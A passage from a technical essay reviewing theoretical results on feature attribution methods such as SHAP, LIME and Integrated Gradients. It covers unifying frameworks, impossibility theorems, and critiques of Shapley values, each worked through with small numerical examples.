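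The three choices closely match the imputation, the game and the type of effect. But Covert and colleagues allow any summary of the set function, including LIME's regression. Functional ANOVA describes a summary by the weight it gives each interaction. It therefore covers fewer methods, but can be used to predict how far two of them will differ.

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, start from approximation. They treat an explanation as a simple model g, usually linear, that imitates the black-box model F near the explained input x. The best g minimises

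E[ℓ(F, g, x, ξ)],

where ξ is random noise that alters the input and ℓ is a loss that measures the mismatch between F and g. The distribution of the noise defines the neighbourhood in which g should be accurate. Han and colleagues show that eight methods fit this description. LIME and KernelSHAP switch features on and off and match the model's outputs. SmoothGrad adds normally distributed noise and matches its gradients, while Integrated Gradients scales the whole input by a random factor between 0 and 1 and matches gradients too.

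LIME and KernelSHAP are a pair that the three frameworks sort differently:

| Framework | Starting point | LIME and KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Covert and colleagues | Removing features | Both fit, with different summaries |
| Han and colleagues | Approximating the model near an input | Same loss, different neighbourhoods |
| Fumagalli and colleagues | Dividing the model into components | KernelSHAP gives partial effects, but LIME doesn't fully fit |

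The approximation view also connects perturbation methods with gradient methods. C-LIME, a variant of LIME, adds the same kind of noise as SmoothGrad but fits a linear model to the outputs instead of averaging derivatives. Han and colleagues cite an earlier proof that the two methods converge to the same explanation. So two methods can agree even if only one of them uses derivatives.

Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. However accurate an explanation is in one neighbourhood, its error in some other neighbourhood is at least the smallest worst-case error that any simple model could achieve over all inputs. With x1 fixed at 1, the small model's output is 2 + x2², and every straight line misses this curve by at least 0.5 somewhere between x2 = 0 and x2 = 2. The tangent at x2 = 2, whose slope is the plain gradient, is exact there but misses by 4 at x2 = 0. The line through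 the two endpoints, whose slope is the occlusion result divided by the distance, is exact at both ends but misses by 1 in the middle.

If the model is linear, d is 0 and the theorem imposes no constraint. Han and colleagues conclude that otherwise it is futile to look for the best explanation without specifying a neighbourhood. They recommend methods that can recover the model exactly when it is simple enough. This is a sensible test of an approximation, but it suits some purposes better than others. For the model 3·x1 at x1 = 2, an approximation should return the coefficient 3, but someone dividing the prediction among features, with a baseline of 0, needs x1's contribution, which is 6.

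### Are the usual axioms too restrictive?

In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) question the axioms that people use to justify the methods these frameworks organise. They consider methods that satisfy linearity and completeness for a fixed baseline, and that give 0 to any feature the model ignores. They prove that, for a smooth model, each attribution equals the model's derivative with respect to that feature at any chosen point, times the feature's distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. If the method also responds only gradually to changes in the model, the remainder is small for nearly linear models.

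Taimeskhanov and Garreau conclude that the axioms bring every method close to Gradient times Input, and that the other methods may share its known faults. But their limit on the remainder grows with the model's curvature and the number of features, so it allows large differences. At (1, 2) in the small model, the Shapley values are 4 and 2, whereas Gradient times Input gives 6 and 8. The methods do agree on linear models, where their shared answer, coefficient times distance, is a reasonable attribution.

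Their alternative keeps linearity and adds a continuity condition, which requires two models with nearly the same outputs everywhere to have close attributions. They begin with models that return 1 inside a box of inputs and 0 outside it. Any continuous model is close to a weighted sum of these models, so choosing their attributions determines the attributions for every continuous model.

Suppose two features range from 0 to 1, and the box runs from a to b for x1 and from c to d for x2. Taimeskhanov and Garreau suggest giving x1 an attribution of d − c if its value lies between a and b, and 0 otherwise. If the box covers nearly the whole range of x2, then x1 mainly determines whether an input is inside, so x1 gets most of the credit. Adding up x1's attributions over all the boxes gives its partial dependence, which is the model's average output when x1 keeps its value and x2 varies evenly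 over its range.

Without subtracting a reference value, a feature that the model ignores gets the average prediction instead of 0. A different choice for the boxes would correct this, and another would produce Shapley values with a fixed baseline. In the small model, the Shapley value of x1 is just a weighted sum of four outputs:

½·F(1, 0) − ½·F(0, 0) + ½·F(1, 2) − ½·F(0, 2) = 1 − 0 + 3 − 0 = 4.

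The framework therefore covers many methods but doesn't determine which one to use. It excludes the plain gradient, because a tiny fluctuation in the model's output can greatly change its derivative. Someone still has to decide how much credit a feature deserves for a box, which is no easier than choosing the imputation and effect.

### When a correct attribution does not answer the question

The three hypothetical models below each have one feature. Each model's output is linear between the values shown and keeps the same slope beyond x = 1. We explain the prediction at x = 1 with a baseline of 0.

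| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.5 | Output at 1 | Attribution | If x rises slightly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Output rises |
| B | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 | Output falls |
| C | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Output stays the same |

The attribution of 2 is correct in every row, because the prediction is 2 above the baseline output. With one feature there are no interactions, so occlusion, the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients all agree. Functional ANOVA explains exactly what the 2 means, but a user cannot tell from that number whether to raise x.

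Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a theorem about this problem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They ask how the output behaves when one feature moves within a distance δ of its actual value and the others stay fixed. A user who sees only the attribution must decide between two descriptions of that behavior, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls with this feature".

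They measure success in the worst case. Specificity is the lowest probability of a correct decision among all models that fit the first description, and sensitivity is the lowest among all models that fit the second. Someone who always picks the first description has a specificity of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, and someone who flips a coin has 0.5 for both. Under the theorem's assumptions, the user cannot beat such guessing:

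specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The method is complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP with marginal imputation both qualify.
- The feature varies continuously around its actual value, and part of the baseline distribution lies outside the neighbourhood in question.
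- The model could be any member of a rich class, which includes models with either behaviour near the input and straight pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size form such a class.

The proof generalises the table above. It fixes the model's behaviour near the input, then adjusts a straight piece further away to give the attribution any desired value. Two models can therefore have the same attribution while behaving in opposite ways near the input, or different attributions while behaving identically there. The constructed models have no interactions, so switching from a partial effect to a full or pure effect with the same baseline would not help. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional imputation but do not prove it.

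The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that SHAP is useless for a typical trained model. Bilodeau and colleagues also calculate an average for a simple family of functions that includes a·x² − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, they find that the attribution and the slope have opposite signs in 25 to 50 percent of cases. Their proof assumes that the baseline distribution has a mean of 0, but the stated result omits this condition. With a single baseline of 0.8, which satisfies the stated conditions, the signs differ in about 2 percent of cases.

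### What the experiments found

Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight real datasets, five tabular and three image. For 20 test inputs per dataset, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range in both directions. They checked whether the attributions predicted both which direction gave the higher average output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

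SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On tabular data, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better. On images, every method was close to random.

The tabular results are good evidence that SHAP attributions are a poor guide to the effects of small input changes, even in ordinary trained networks. The image results are harder to interpret because the SHAP software blocked out groups of pixels, while the questions concerned single pixels. The version of LIME in these experiments, much like C-LIME, fitted a linear model to copies of the input with small amounts of random noise added. Its successes may not hold for the usual LIME software, which works with intervals or superpixels.

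Bilodeau and colleagues also criticise a study of cancer trials that interpreted Shapley values near 0 as evidence that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on a measure of patient survival. Their theorem doesn't strictly apply here, because it requires features with more than a few possible values, and a criterion has only two, in force or not. The inference is still unsafe, because a main effect and an interaction can cancel in a Shapley value.

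### What the theorem leaves standing

All the methods correctly describe how a linear model responds to changes. For any differentiable model, the plain gradient describes the response to sufficiently small changes. Users can test larger changes directly by running the model again with a different input, such as a higher income to see whether the score rises.

If the output can change only at a limited rate, enough runs make such a test as reliable as desired. In an example with ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues test whether changing the feature values by 5 percent can change the output by more than 1 percent. About 20,000 runs detect such sensitivity more than 90 percent of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together.

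None of this contradicts reading the attributions as a division of the prediction relative to a baseline. The theorem limits what a user can infer from one method's attributions, and it would hold even if all methods agreed. Sarpong and Commey instead describe it as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, and that methods must therefore disagree. But SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both of the theorem's requirements for methods.

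A different theorem, in *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), does show that certain requirements for ranking correlated features conflict across equally good models. If x1 and x2 carry nearly the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies on x1 and another a model that relies on x2. A ranking faithful to each model then changes between runs, so a stable ranking must misdescribe one of the models or leave the two features unranked. A computer has checked the proof, which confirms that the conclusions follow from the paper's assumptions but not that those assumptions describe real models.

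### Does one explanation narrow down the possible models?

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask how much a local explanation reveals about the whole model. They start with every model that the user considers possible and that gives the observed prediction. An explanation rules out those that would have had a different explanation. Günther and colleagues call the explanation informative only if the remaining set has lower Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well the functions in a set can fit random labels.

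By this standard, gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP values are uninformative if it could be any decision tree. A function with a known slope at one point can still take almost any shape elsewhere, so the set of possible functions is just as flexible as before. Gradients become informative when the model's slopes and curvature have known limits, and SHAP values become informative when the tree is known to be shallow. Another solution is to give explanations that hold for a whole region around the input.

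Günther and colleagues conclude that without such additions, local explanations of complex models provide no tangible information. They doubt that current methods could satisfy Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which establishes a right to an explanation. Their conclusion is somewhat stronger than their definition supports, because an explanation that is uninformative by that definition can still rule out many models. In the small model, a Shapley value of 4 for x1 with a known baseline rules out every model that ignores x1. That may be useful to a person affected by one decision. The lack of information is a more serious problem for an auditor who wants to predict how the model treats other people.

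### Features that guarantee a prediction

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compares Shapley values with a logical definition of relevance. A set of features guarantees a prediction if the output stays the same whatever values the other features take. The set is irreducible if dropping any of its features would lose the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one irreducible set, and irrelevant otherwise.

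Suppose an insurer charges 300 to everyone on a flat-rate plan. Customers without the plan pay 200 if they are low-risk and 600 if they are high-risk. All four combinations are equally common, so the average premium is 350. A low-risk customer on the flat-rate plan pays 300, and the plan alone guarantees this. The plan is therefore relevant and the risk level irrelevant, but the Shapley values rank them the other way round:

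| Order | Plan adds | Risk level adds | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan joins first | 300 − 350 = −50 | 300 − 300 = 0 | −50 |
| Risk level joins first | 300 − 250 = 50 | 250 − 350 = −100 | −50 |
| Average | 0 | −50 | −50 |

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* shows that irrelevant features can have nonzero Shapley values, relevant features can have a value of 0, and irrelevant features can rank above relevant ones. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can rank above relevant ones for functions with yes-or-no values and any number of variables. Both papers conclude that Shapley values can mislead people who use them to make decisions.

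In the insurance example, functional ANOVA shows where the ranking comes from. The main effects are −50 for the plan and −100 for the risk level, and the interaction is 100, half of which cancels the plan's main effect. The Shapley values correctly divide the difference from the average premium, but they do not show what fixed the premium at 300.

This defence doesn't help anyone who wanted to know which feature determined the outcome, but it does mean that the examples count against one use of Shapley values, not the calculation itself. The examples also don't show how often such reversals happen in trained models, and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* calls for more research on which functions have these problems.

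Full effects give the expected answer here, 50 for the plan and 0 for the risk level, but they fail in other cases. In the earlier model where either savings or a guarantor is enough, an applicant with both has two irreducible sets of one feature each. So both features are relevant, but each has a full effect of 0.

A more reliable solution is to change the game so that v(S) is 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. Adding an irrelevant feature to a set never changes v from 0 to 1, so the feature's Shapley value is always 0. Adding a relevant feature does so for at least one set and never lowers v, so the feature's Shapley value is always positive. In the insurance example, the plan gets 1 and the risk level gets 0. For the applicant with both savings and a guarantor, each feature gets ½.

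This game also has drawbacks. Checking a guarantee means considering every value the other features could take, including combinations that never occur, which is difficult for a large model. For numerical predictions, someone must also decide how much the output may vary before it counts as different. The attributions now sum to 1, so they no longer show how many dollars each feature adds to the premium. A customer who wants to know why they pay $50 less than average would still need the original game.
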